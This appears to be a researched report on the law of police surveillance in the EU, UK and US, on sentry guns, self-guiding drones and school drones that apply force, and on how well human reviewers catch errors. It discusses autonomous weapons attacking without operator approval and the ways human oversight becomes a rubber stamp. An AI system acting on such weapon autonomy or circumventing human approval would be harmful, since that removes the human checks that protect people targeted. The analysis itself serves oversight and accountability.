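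A search for a kidnapped child at a railway station could pass these tests. Scanning a shopping street for an afternoon against a watchlist of 18,000 people, as in the Met's deployments, would be very hard to justify under any of the exceptions. The ban covers live identification, including after a short delay, but a police force that searches last week's recording comes under separate, looser rules. Shops that scan faces for their own purposes also fall outside the ban and mainly have to satisfy data protection law.

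Article 2(3) of the AI Act contains a much larger exclusion, for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body uses them. A company that runs cameras solely for an intelligence service could be outside the Act, while an army that lends its cameras to police for a murder investigation would bring that use back under it. Governments have a good deal of freedom to decide what threatens national security, so the same camera might need a judge's approval for one use and none under the Act for another. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply in both cases.

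### Live facial recognition in Britain

Britain has no equivalent ban, and no statute specifically on police facial recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) describes the legal basis as a patchwork of common law, data protection and human rights legislation. It says that Croydon residents who want to understand the cameras on their high street would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the local force's detailed policies.

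Judges have supplied much of the detail. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, because its policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court did not rule the technology itself unlawful, so forces could respond by writing tighter policies.

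On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the next major challenge, to the Met's September 2024 policy. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had mistaken for his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, had argued that the policy still let officers scan faces across much of London. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations such as major events, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a written chain of authorisation. The judges said this was very different from an individual officer's "hunch".

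The court did not rule on whether the policy was disproportionate or whether the force had breached its equality duty, because the claimants did not raise either point. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the decision would go to appeal.

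The national guidance requires an officer ranked superintendent or above to approve each deployment in writing. An inspector can approve one in an emergency, but a superintendent must then confirm or stop it. The Met draws up each watchlist less than 24 hours before a deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*. These rules do constrain the police, but only people who work for the police apply them. A force can also suspend its own deployments. Biometric Update reports that Essex Police did so in March 2026 over accuracy and bias, then revised its procedures and said it was confident it could resume.

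On 4 November 2026 the UK government announced a law specific to facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes a new watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using the technology. Police would have to follow a statutory code, and a separate code would cover shops and other businesses. The policing minister told the BBC that she would not expect police to use facial recognition cameras over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*.

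None of this was law by mid-November, and the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill to Parliament. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police biometrics, broadly welcomed the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Big Brother Watch objects that codes of practice "offer little legal accountability if breached". Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that twelve rights groups want a judge or independent authority to approve each deployment. This would bring Britain close to the EU model.

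### American warrants and the data market

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and allows warrants only if they are based on probable cause and specifically describe what officers will search or seize. Watching someone in a public street generally does not count as a search, so police can usually film there without a warrant.

Courts have been stricter about tracking people over time. In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain days or months of location records from a phone company. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to planes that filmed most of Baltimore, because police could use the stored images to reconstruct people's movements. Courts could eventually apply the same reasoning to a dense network of number-plate cameras, but probably not to a single camera that photographs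 a passing car.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie*, a case about a few hours of location data (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had used a geofence warrant, which starts with a place and time instead of a suspect and asks a company which phones were there. The justices held 6–3 that getting the data was a search (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Such a search generally requires a warrant (Bomboy, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, 2026).

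The justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in this case met the requirements of probable cause and particularity, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. That is a hard question for any geofence, because most people inside it have done nothing to attract suspicion. EFF recounts that the trial judge in *Chatrie* found no probable cause to search everyone in a busy area of more than 70,000 square metres, but admitted the evidence because police had relied on the warrant in good faith, so a successful privacy challenge may not keep the evidence out of a trial.

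An agency that needs a warrant to demand location data may be able to buy similar data instead. Brokers collect locations from phone apps and advertising systems and sell them to anyone who pays, including governments. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for bought data. Its staff had searched the locations of phones in the United States five times in two and a half years. The agency had set the rules for those searches itself, and no judge had to approve them.

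*Chatrie* weakens one argument for such purchases, because the majority rejected the idea that people give up their privacy just by using a phone normally. But police had compelled Google to hand over records, whereas an agency that buys data compels nobody, so lower courts could still treat purchases differently. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to ban many of these purchases, but the Senate did not. More than two dozen groups renewed the demand for a ban in November 2026, warning that AI makes it cheaper to analyse Americans' data at scale, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reports that a separate bill to require probable cause for federal access to private digital data had been in committee since April.

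Some American cities add a political check. Under Oakland's 2018 surveillance ordinance, a department must publish an impact report and a use policy, and get the council's approval for both, before it buys a new surveillance tool. Councillors weigh the cost and the likely effect on residents, and can reconsider when they receive annual reports. San Francisco adopted similar rules in 2019 and banned its own departments from using facial recognition. In 2024, however, its voters let police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before bringing a policy to the city's legislators. These ordinances apply only to a city's own departments, not to federal agencies operating there.

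### When soldiers or spies own the system

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the US armed forces from enforcing the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Courts and Pentagon rules treat it mainly as a ban on soldiers taking a direct part in arrests, searches and seizures, so it limits surveillance less. Other statutes let the military give police information that it gathers during normal operations, lend them equipment and, for some purposes, operate it. For example, a soldier might lawfully tell police where a truck is heading but could not lawfully stop it.

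The Posse Comitatus Act also does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, and the Insurrection Act lets a president use federal troops to enforce the law in some emergencies. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had broken the Posse Comitatus Act when it used troops in Los Angeles, and the government appealed.

Intelligence agencies have broader powers to collect data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the National Security Agency (NSA) collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. A special court reviews the targeting rules each year, but analysts choose the targets. An analyst needs a reason to expect that a target will provide foreign intelligence, but doesn't need evidence of a crime. There were nearly 300,000 targets in 2024.

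Secrecy also makes the surveillance hard to challenge, because people rarely have proof that an agency is secretly watching them. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over the Army's monitoring of civilian protest because the plaintiffs showed no specific harm beyond a chilling effect. In *Clapper* (2013), it rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications.

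That leaves official review bodies, which can lack members or information. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when President Trump removed its three Democratic members. In 2026 press reports described an undisclosed ruling in which the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filters to find Americans' messages without logging these as searches. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, argues that such searches escaped audit. If so, the FBI's claim that over 99% of its searches comply with the rules would not account for them. The ruling is still secret, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the breach was.

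Surveillance can be kept secret and still require independent approval. British intelligence agencies normally need a warrant approved by both a minister and a judicial commissioner to intercept a person's communications. The warrant lasts six months unless it is renewed.

### How permission spreads

Permission to collect data for one purpose can become permission to search it for another. Section 702 is the best-known example. It targets foreigners, but the NSA also stores their messages with Americans, and the FBI can search for and read the American side without a warrant, as an article on Techdirt explains. Each step has its own legal justification, but together they let a domestic police agency read messages it would have needed a warrant to intercept.

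Britain's passport photographs could follow a similar path. People supply them to travel, and the government keeps them for 80 years. Home Office staff can already search them by face for police, but only for serious crime, national security or the protection of life, and only after other reasonable options have failed. The consultation asked when police systems should be able to search such databases. Letting police search directly would remove the check of having another department consider each request.

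The uses of live cameras are widening too. British immigration officers plan to use live facial recognition for "general immigration enforcement", according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. Their watchlists could include people who have overstayed a visa, which the article describes as a civil matter. The policy names the biometrics commissioner as an outside overseer, but he said nobody had consulted him and that immigration use was outside his remit.

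In the United States, data often move between agencies as well as between purposes. 404 Media reported in May 2025 that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. The search included cameras in states where abortion is legal, and the towns that had bought them had no say in it. Old records can also discourage police from making new searches. According to Biometric Update, Merseyside Police have held off using facial recognition partly because some 300,000 custody photographs are overdue for deletion.

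Police can also use footage from private cameras. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that British police compare images from video doorbells, dashcams and phones with their custody photographs. When a householder hands over one clip of a burglary, both sides know what is being shared, but with a standing connection the owner agrees once and police can then look whenever the terms allow. Passers-by who appear in the footage have no part in the decision to share it.

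When a private group runs a surveillance system, a city council's limits on police may not stop officers from using the results. In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance limited police facial recognition to searches for specific suspects in serious crimes. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that for about two years a private group, Project NOLA, had used facial recognition on its own cameras to scan the streets for wanted people and had sent live alerts to officers' phones. The police chief paused the alerts that April.

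### The case for broad powers

Police often begin with a crime and no suspect. A rule requiring evidence about a named person would have blocked the geofence that led to the bank robber in *Chatrie*, unless officers had first identified him another way. Intelligence agencies similarly argue that an early tip about a plot may justify searching data the government already holds, long before the tip amounts to probable cause. The FBI also says that some searches for information about Americans are meant to warn victims of hacking or foreign spying.

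Officials can also point to results. The Home Office credits the fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests in six months. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used live facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Officers would have struggled to spot them by eye in such a crowd. In the government's survey of 3,920 adults, 88% accepted the use of live facial recognition against terrorism and 56% against antisocial behaviour. Support is broad but falls as the offence becomes less serious, a pattern consistent with the EU's exceptions.

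Opponents reply that broad powers outlast the governments that ask for them. The groups that wrote to Congress in November say officials have abused Section 702 to spy on protesters, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Scanning a protest could also deter lawful demonstrators, even if every match is correct and police delete everyone else's data. The High Court accepted that live facial recognition can affect freedom of expression and assembly, and relied partly on the Met's duty to consider these effects before each deployment.

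Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House failed to pass a short extension of Section 702 on 11 June 2026. The authority expired the next day, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, but he wanted a prompt renewal in case internet companies stopped complying. This is weak evidence that the power is dispensable, since the court orders have kept most of it running. It is also weak evidence about the effects of a warrant requirement, which would restrict searches for Americans but not the collection of foreign messages.

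Disagreement over outside approval is partly about how many cases a judge would have to review. A judge can consider a kidnapping within an hour, and the EU's 24-hour rule allows police to act before the judge does. No judge could examine the case for each of 18,000 people on a watchlist every time police park a van in a high street. Independent approval would therefore hinder police little in the emergencies that officials cite most often, but a great deal in the routine deployments that campaigners most want to stop.

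## How security machines apply force

Sensors that an owner has permission to use for watching a fence or a hallway can also help aim a weapon there. An engagement, meaning one use of force from the first alert to the last shot, usually has seven steps: detection, classification, tracking, warning, authorisation, firing or contact, and stopping. A person can still change a great deal at the detection step but very little at the firing or contact step.

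### One engagement, step by step

Suppose an army has put a remote-controlled machine gun on a border tower, and a man walks towards the fence at night.

The sensors first detect a person as a warm patch in a thermal image, a radar echo or a vibration in the ground. Software compares these readings with the usual background and raises an alert if the difference is large enough. Fog or a low wall can hide a person, and an animal such as a goat can trigger a false alert. At this stage, soldiers can still adjust the sensors, change the strip of ground they cover or leave the gun unloaded.

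Next, software classifies the patch by its size, shape and movement, which takes far more detail than detecting it. John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, found in the 1950s that observers needed the equivalent of about two pixels across a target to notice it half the time, but about 13 to identify it. By that rule, a camera that can just detect a man at 4 kilometres can identify a target only within about 600 metres. Even a sharp picture may show only that the man is carrying something long. An operator who cannot tell whether he is a fighter or a farmer can wait or send a patrol.

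The system then tracks him. A laser measures his distance, and a computer predicts where he will be when the bullet arrives. If the bullet takes one second and he is running at 5 metres per second, the gun has to aim 5 metres ahead of him, but he may turn in that second. When two people cross paths, the tracker can switch to the wrong person. The operator can cancel the track, but has to notice the switch first.

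A warning by loudspeaker, siren or light gives a person a chance to leave or surrender, but they have to notice it, understand it and have time to obey. Someone then has to see that they have obeyed. Software can learn to recognise raised arms, but people also surrender by dropping a rifle or lying down, and a wounded person may be unable to do either.

Designs differ most in how they authorise force. A soldier may have to approve each shot (in the loop), be able to cancel it (on the loop) or have no say in it (out of the loop). Being able to approve or cancel a shot does not guarantee good judgement, and the evidence on human reviewers bears on how good that judgement is. The soldier also needs a working link to the gun. Jamming or a damaged mast can break that link, so the designers have to choose in advance whether the weapon then stops or carries on.

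Nobody can recall a bullet once it is fired. An explosive drone is slower, and its pilot can turn it away until the last moment if the control link holds. Bystanders near or behind the target are also at risk, no matter who approved the shot.

The gun also has to stop firing if its target surrenders or falls wounded. A motion sensor can show that a person has stopped moving, but not why. In 2023 a Russian soldier near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. Its operators saw him on video, dropped him a note and led him to Ukrainian lines, according to The Wall Street Journal. He survived because the operators were watching live and were willing to change their plan.

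### Sentry guns and assisted aiming

Real systems automate different parts of this sequence, and the most automated ones have the thinnest public record.

| System | Who or what finds a possible target | Chooses whom or what to attack | Aims or steers | Releases force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1, South Korea | Software | A soldier; software in a reported automatic mode | Software | A soldier; software in a reported automatic mode |
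| Gaza fence guns, Israel | Sensors and soldiers | A soldier | A soldier, remotely | A soldier, with a commander's approval |
| Turrets in and near Hebron | A soldier, with cameras | A soldier | Software, once the soldier has chosen | A soldier |
| Self-guiding drones, Ukraine | The pilot | The pilot | The pilot, then software | The pilot commits the drone before the last stretch |
| Kargu-2, as a UN panel described it | Software | Software | Software | Software |
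| School drones, Florida | School staff and pilots | Pilots and their commander | The pilot | The pilot |

Samsung Techwin, a South Korean arms maker, unveiled the SGR-A1 in 2006 to guard the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. It combined day and thermal cameras, a laser rangefinder, a loudspeaker and a machine gun. It was advertised as able to detect targets up to 4 kilometres away by day, demand a password aloud, and treat raised arms as surrender. Classification is easier in the zone than almost anywhere else, because the software can treat anyone there, including a defector, as an intruder.

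It is less clear whether the SGR-A1 can fire without a person's approval. A Samsung engineer told IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that a person should make the final decision, but the magazine reported that the gun also had an automatic mode. When the South Korean army tried the guns at the border in 2010, a company spokesman said they could not fire by themselves. Both accounts could be true if the army's version lacked the automatic mode or kept it switched off. No SGR-A1 is known to have shot anyone, so the only evidence for the claims about passwords and surrender is the maker's statements and demonstrations.

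Israel's guns on the Gaza fence are less automated, and soldiers have killed people with them. The state-owned company Rafael built the system, Sentry Tech, and the army began installing it around 2008. Sensors along the fence alert soldiers in a control room, who look through the tower's camera, ask a commander for approval and fire by remote control. Defense News reported in 2007 that officers hoped to automate more of the process later, but in the operation Israeli newspapers described in 2010, a soldier still fired the gun.

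Remote-controlled guns depend on a communications link that an attacker can cut. On 7 October 2023, Hamas drones dropped explosives on the guns along the Gaza fence and on the communications towers that served them, according to The New York Times, and Israeli soldiers lost the weapons and much of their view of the fence. A gun that cannot fire without its operator is safer for civilians nearby, but it also gives attackers a good reason to hit the link first. Armies facing that problem will be tempted to let the gun fire without an operator.

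The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in 2022 that the army had mounted a remote-controlled turret over a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. Its maker, Smart Shooter, also sells a rifle sight that works similarly. The soldier marks a target and holds the trigger, and the computer releases the shot only when it calculates that it will hit. The army said it was examining the turret for crowd control, without live ammunition. At the al-Aroub refugee camp, north of the city, the Associated Press found two similar turrets that could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Residents said soldiers had used the turrets.

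Smart Shooter says that a person chooses the target and that better aim spares bystanders. Better aim probably does reduce stray shots, but it also makes a soldier more likely to hit someone they have wrongly targeted.

### Drones that guide themselves at the end

Pilots in Ukraine steer small explosive drones using video from an onboard camera. Jammers near the target often break the radio link in the last few hundred metres, and so do hills and buildings as the drone descends. Several companies sell modules that take over at this point. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks that part of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the signal is lost.

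Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures do not come from a controlled comparison, and results must vary with the pilot, the weather and the jamming. But Ukrainian units use autonomous navigation modules in combat, so the claim rests on more than marketing.

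Under the Pentagon's definitions such a drone is semi-autonomous, because the pilot selected the target. But a drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. If it has lost its link to the pilot, nobody can call off the attack in that time, even if a soldier beside the vehicle raises his hands or a civilian car pulls up. The tracker can also switch from the vehicle to a nearby shadow or a similar vehicle.

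Some weapons are designed to find their own targets. In March 2021, a United Nations panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya reported that during fighting there in 2020, drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. News outlets soon reported that a machine might have hunted people without orders for the first time.

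The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya, in breach of the embargo, but it does not establish that one attacked anybody in autonomous mode. The panel described no particular autonomous strike, named no victim of one and published no flight log showing who or what had selected a target. A drone programmed to attack without a data link to its operator may still have had one when it was used.

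STM, the manufacturer, had advertised the drone's autonomous operation and image recognition. After the report came out, its chief executive told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. These statements do not settle the matter, because the company had an obvious reason to overstate the drone's autonomy in its marketing and to play it down after the report. An autonomous attack in Libya is possible, but nobody has publicly proved that one happened.

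### Drones in school hallways

In 2026, American schools began to install drones flown by company employees about 1,000 miles away. The employees decide whether to use force on someone inside a school, and the drones do not choose targets. Mithril Defense, of Austin, Texas, sells the system as Campus Guardian Angel. Its first installation is at Deltona High School, a school of about 1,700 students north of Orlando, Florida, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*.

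An engagement in a school begins when staff press a panic button or use an app. DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026) lists a second trigger, a camera whose software detects a weapon. But in Central Florida Public Media's *3 states are testing out drones as a way to stop school shootings* (2026), the company's chief executive, Justin Marston, says the drones come out only when staff report an imminent threat to life. The difference matters because weapon-detection software makes mistakes. In October 2025, such a system at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and police handcuffed him.

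The alarm reaches a team in Austin. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes the team members' jobs. One person follows the attacker, another picks the best views from the school's cameras, and one of the pilots finds the school's police officer and talks to officers as they arrive. Four more people speak with teachers, police on site and whoever raised the alarm. A tactical commander, usually with a background in hostage rescue, directs the response. The pilots navigate with a 3D model of the building. DroneXL reports that they launch the drones in waves of three and that a battery lasts 10 to 15 minutes.

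Marston described how the drones escalate force in Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025). The drone sounds a siren, and the pilot tells the attacker to drop the gun and lie down. If he refuses, the pilot pepper-sprays him (later reports describe a gel). If he keeps going, the pilot rams him with the drone at 50 or 60 mph, which Marston compares to being hit with a baseball bat. Strobe lights add to the confusion. The Washington Times (2025) also listed flash-bang grenades, which most later accounts leave out. Yona, a legal writer, reports in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?* that tasers and pellet guns were allegedly discussed too, but that the school refused them.

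The Washington Times reports that the drones weigh 4 to 6 pounds. At those speeds they would carry roughly 450 to 980 joules, four to eight times the energy of a baseball thrown at 90 mph. The company calls the effects "less-lethal", which is more accurate than the "nonlethal" used in much press coverage, because such a blow to a child's head could kill.

#### Fifteen seconds

Mithril aims to respond within 5 seconds of the alarm, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. Reaching him in time is probably the easy part, because a drone that launches after 5 seconds and averages 30 mph can cover about 130 metres by the 15-second mark. Deltona's plan called for 39 drones in boxes around the campus, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Drones vs. active shooter* (2026).

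Finding the attacker is harder. The school safety consultant Michael Dorn points out in Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026) that several teachers often press their buttons at once, and that a gunman may have moved to another part of the building before anyone locates him. The response also begins only at the alarm, after the shooting has started. Marston says most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds. If a teacher needs 30 seconds to recognise gunfire and reach the button, even a perfect 60-second response ends 90 seconds into the attack.

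The drones also cannot pass through closed doors, Blad reports, although they carry a lance that can break windows that lack ballistic film. A school in lockdown closes its classroom doors, so the drones may work better against an attacker in a hallway than against one who has shut himself in with a class. In the 2022 massacre in Uvalde, Texas, which Marston cites as his inspiration, the gunman was inside classrooms for over an hour while police waited outside.

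#### Permission to use force

In November 2025 The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorise force. By April 2026, according to DroneXL, the pilots reserved the right to act independently, though Marston said the company defers to police in most cases.

If the pilots always waited for police permission, the 15-second target would be almost meaningless, because the officer who could give permission may be running towards gunfire. But if they do not wait, police permission is no longer a condition for using force, and an officer who knows that the boy in the corridor is a fleeing student has to tell the pilot in Austin before the pilot acts. Deputies from the county sheriff's office have practised communicating with the pilots at Deltona, according to Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?*, which should help.

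#### Which schools have the drones

Reports clearly describe a system that pilots can use at only one school, Deltona. Florida also chose Boyd H. Anderson High School, near Fort Lauderdale, and Godby High School in Tallahassee for its $557,000 trial. It has approved another $564,000 for the following school year. In Colorado, John Adams Academy, a charter school that starts at kindergarten, is paying for its own drones.

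Georgia budgeted about $550,000 for five schools. WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings* names Coffee County, Gainesville, River Ridge and Statesboro high schools, and Troup County, which replaced Forsyth Central after that school dropped out. The others were still deciding whether to take part when WABE updated its article, so a state's announcement that it has selected a school is weak evidence that the school has any drones installed. The company's own numbers need similar care, because The Washington Times reported in 2025 that 500 drones were on trial at dozens of schools, months before Deltona became the first to install the system.

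Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting. Mithril has tested them in simulations and demonstrations, and Marston says the tests included joint exercises with a Texas school district and the FBI. A demonstration at Deltona in May 2026 sent three drones against a plastic dummy, which an officer then tackled. This showed that the drones can launch and fly indoors, but it did not test them against a person who shoots back, hides among students or surrenders.

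#### Objections from safety experts

Most of the experts' objections are about hitting the wrong person. Kenneth Trump, who runs a school security consultancy, told Straight Arrow that the plan seems to assume a visible suspect in an otherwise empty hallway. Curtis Lavarello, another consultant, fears that a pilot could hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman, especially after a false alarm. Mithril acknowledges that it could accidentally injure students, according to DroneXL. Marston responds that experienced people fly and command every drone. This means software can't choose the wrong target, but the people in Austin can still misread the video.

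Others doubt that the drones would stop an attacker at all. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use firearms in a crisis, told The Washington Times that any distraction is better than nothing but that a killer can keep shooting through it. Supporters reply that an attacker who is fighting off drones has less time to shoot children. That is plausible, and a drone can also enter a room ahead of an officer and show what is inside.

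Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union, like EFF, expects police to overuse remote force, as he says they have overused tasers. Remote force can also be lethal. *Autonomous Platforms in U.S. Law Enforcement* (2018) describes how Dallas police killed a gunman in 2016 by detonating explosives on a robot. Stanley also asks whether a student could hack the drones. Marston says the system has several layers of security and that a hijacking would be "catastrophic". In 2022 the taser maker Axon halted its own plan for armed school drones after nine of the twelve members of its ethics board resigned.

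Mithril charges about 50 cents per square foot a year to lease the equipment and staff the control room. DroneXL estimates that this comes to roughly $8 per child per month, or $96 a year. An education finance researcher had earlier estimated $20 per child a year for the drones and $220 for a full-time guard. The drones are cheaper than a guard even at $96, but a guard can also break up a fight or notice a propped-open door. Dorn and Trump both think schools should get such basics right first.

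Florida plans to count violent incidents at the trial schools, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. The counts will show almost nothing about shootings, because shootings are too rare. Education Week recorded 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2026 by late May. If the year's total were 30, spread over roughly 100,000 public schools, a group of nine average schools would have one about every 370 years. The first launch outside a drill is therefore much more likely to follow a false alarm than an attack. Florida could stage false alarms now, with volunteers in the hallways, and record how often the pilots pick out the wrong person.

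## What human approval can and cannot catch

Owners of systems that can lead to an arrest or a killing often promise that a person approves each use. That person can stop a mistake only if they have enough time to check, information from outside the system, the skill to judge that information, and the power to refuse without a penalty.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose an army wants to strike 1,000 targets, and 20 reviewers work on the list for 24 hours without a break. They have 28.8 minutes for each target, enough to find a recent satellite image and ask a colleague about anything odd. Two reviewers would have 2.9 minutes, roughly long enough to read the file. If all 20 reviewers worked eight-hour shifts instead, they would have 9.6 minutes per target.

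Extra time helps little if reviewers have nothing new to look at. Suppose 20 entries on a list of 1,000 are wrong. Reviewers who check each entry against fresh evidence might catch 80% of the errors and miss 4. If they consult the same faulty database that produced the list, they might catch only 10% and miss 18. A second round of review helps much more when reviewers have fresh evidence.

| Review | Wrong entries caught | Wrong entries that pass |
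|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, fresh evidence | 16 | 4 |
| Two reviewers in turn, each with separate fresh evidence | about 19 | about 1 |
| One reviewer, same faulty database | 2 | 18 |
| Two reviewers in turn, same faulty database | 2 to 4 | 16 to 18 |

Being good at recognising faces does not protect a reviewer from being influenced by someone else's verdict. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants learned what a fictional "super-recogniser", a person with an exceptional memory for faces, had decided about a match. Their own decisions shifted towards that verdict, and people who were good at recognising faces were no less affected. A police force that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the second officer compare the pictures before hearing the first officer's conclusion.

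The power to refuse depends on what the organisation rewards. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that where institutions reward speed and volume, software narrows a commander's options long before the commander knows there was a choice. A veto also has little effect if a rejected target goes to one reviewer after another until someone approves it.

Approval records may not reveal any of these problems. If 20 of 1,000 entries are wrong, a reviewer who approves them all without reading them is right 98% of the time, and a perfect reviewer approves 980, so their approval rates differ by only two percentage points. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting pictures of guns and knives into X-ray images and recording whether screeners notice. Armies and police forces could put known errors into their review queues, provided they removed any approved ones before anyone acted on them.

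### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that a person who fires whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the weapon. Diplomats adopted the phrase partly because it left open how much understanding a person needs.

In 2015, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence researchers, tried to make the standard more practical. They proposed that operators should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether an attack is lawful. They also proposed that designers should test the weapon and operators should train with it. An inspector could check much of this from training records and test reports.

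In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more general account with two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If soldiers have good reason not to shoot a man who surrenders, a sentry gun must hold fire when he surrenders to meet this condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the tracking condition to the oversight of software agents. The tracing condition requires that the system's acts be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

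On this account, an approval step is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles in an empty sea without human approval could meet both conditions. A reviewer with 2.9 minutes and an old file could approve a strike on a building that is now a school. That strike could meet neither condition, because the decision does not respond to the building's current use and perhaps nobody in the chain understands which errors the software can catch.

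This makes the account attractive to engineers but worrying to campaigners, who fear it could justify weapons that attack people without anyone's approval. The account also doesn't settle whose reasons count when a commander, a lawyer and a designer disagree. A weapon that responds well to reasons in every test may still fail in a situation nobody thought to test.

Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that opaque software and statistical inference can erode the judgement that the law of war requires, even when a person formally decides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly expects people to rubber-stamp individual approvals as volume grows. It suggests requiring individual approval only for high-stakes cases and monitoring the rest. That could work for a company's refunds, but every entry on a target list is high-stakes.

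### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or miss a problem the machine didn't flag. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues found both errors among students in a simulated flight task. When the automated aid failed to flag an event, students who had the aid missed it more often than students without one.

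Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment with a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, based on features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each person classified ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was described as coming from an algorithm or a human analyst that was either well tested or still in training, and the researchers randomised whether it was correct.

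People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After advice from an algorithm, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But these figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they are a better measure of how much advice influenced people than of how much it misled them. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so taking advice from a supposedly well-tested system may have been sensible.

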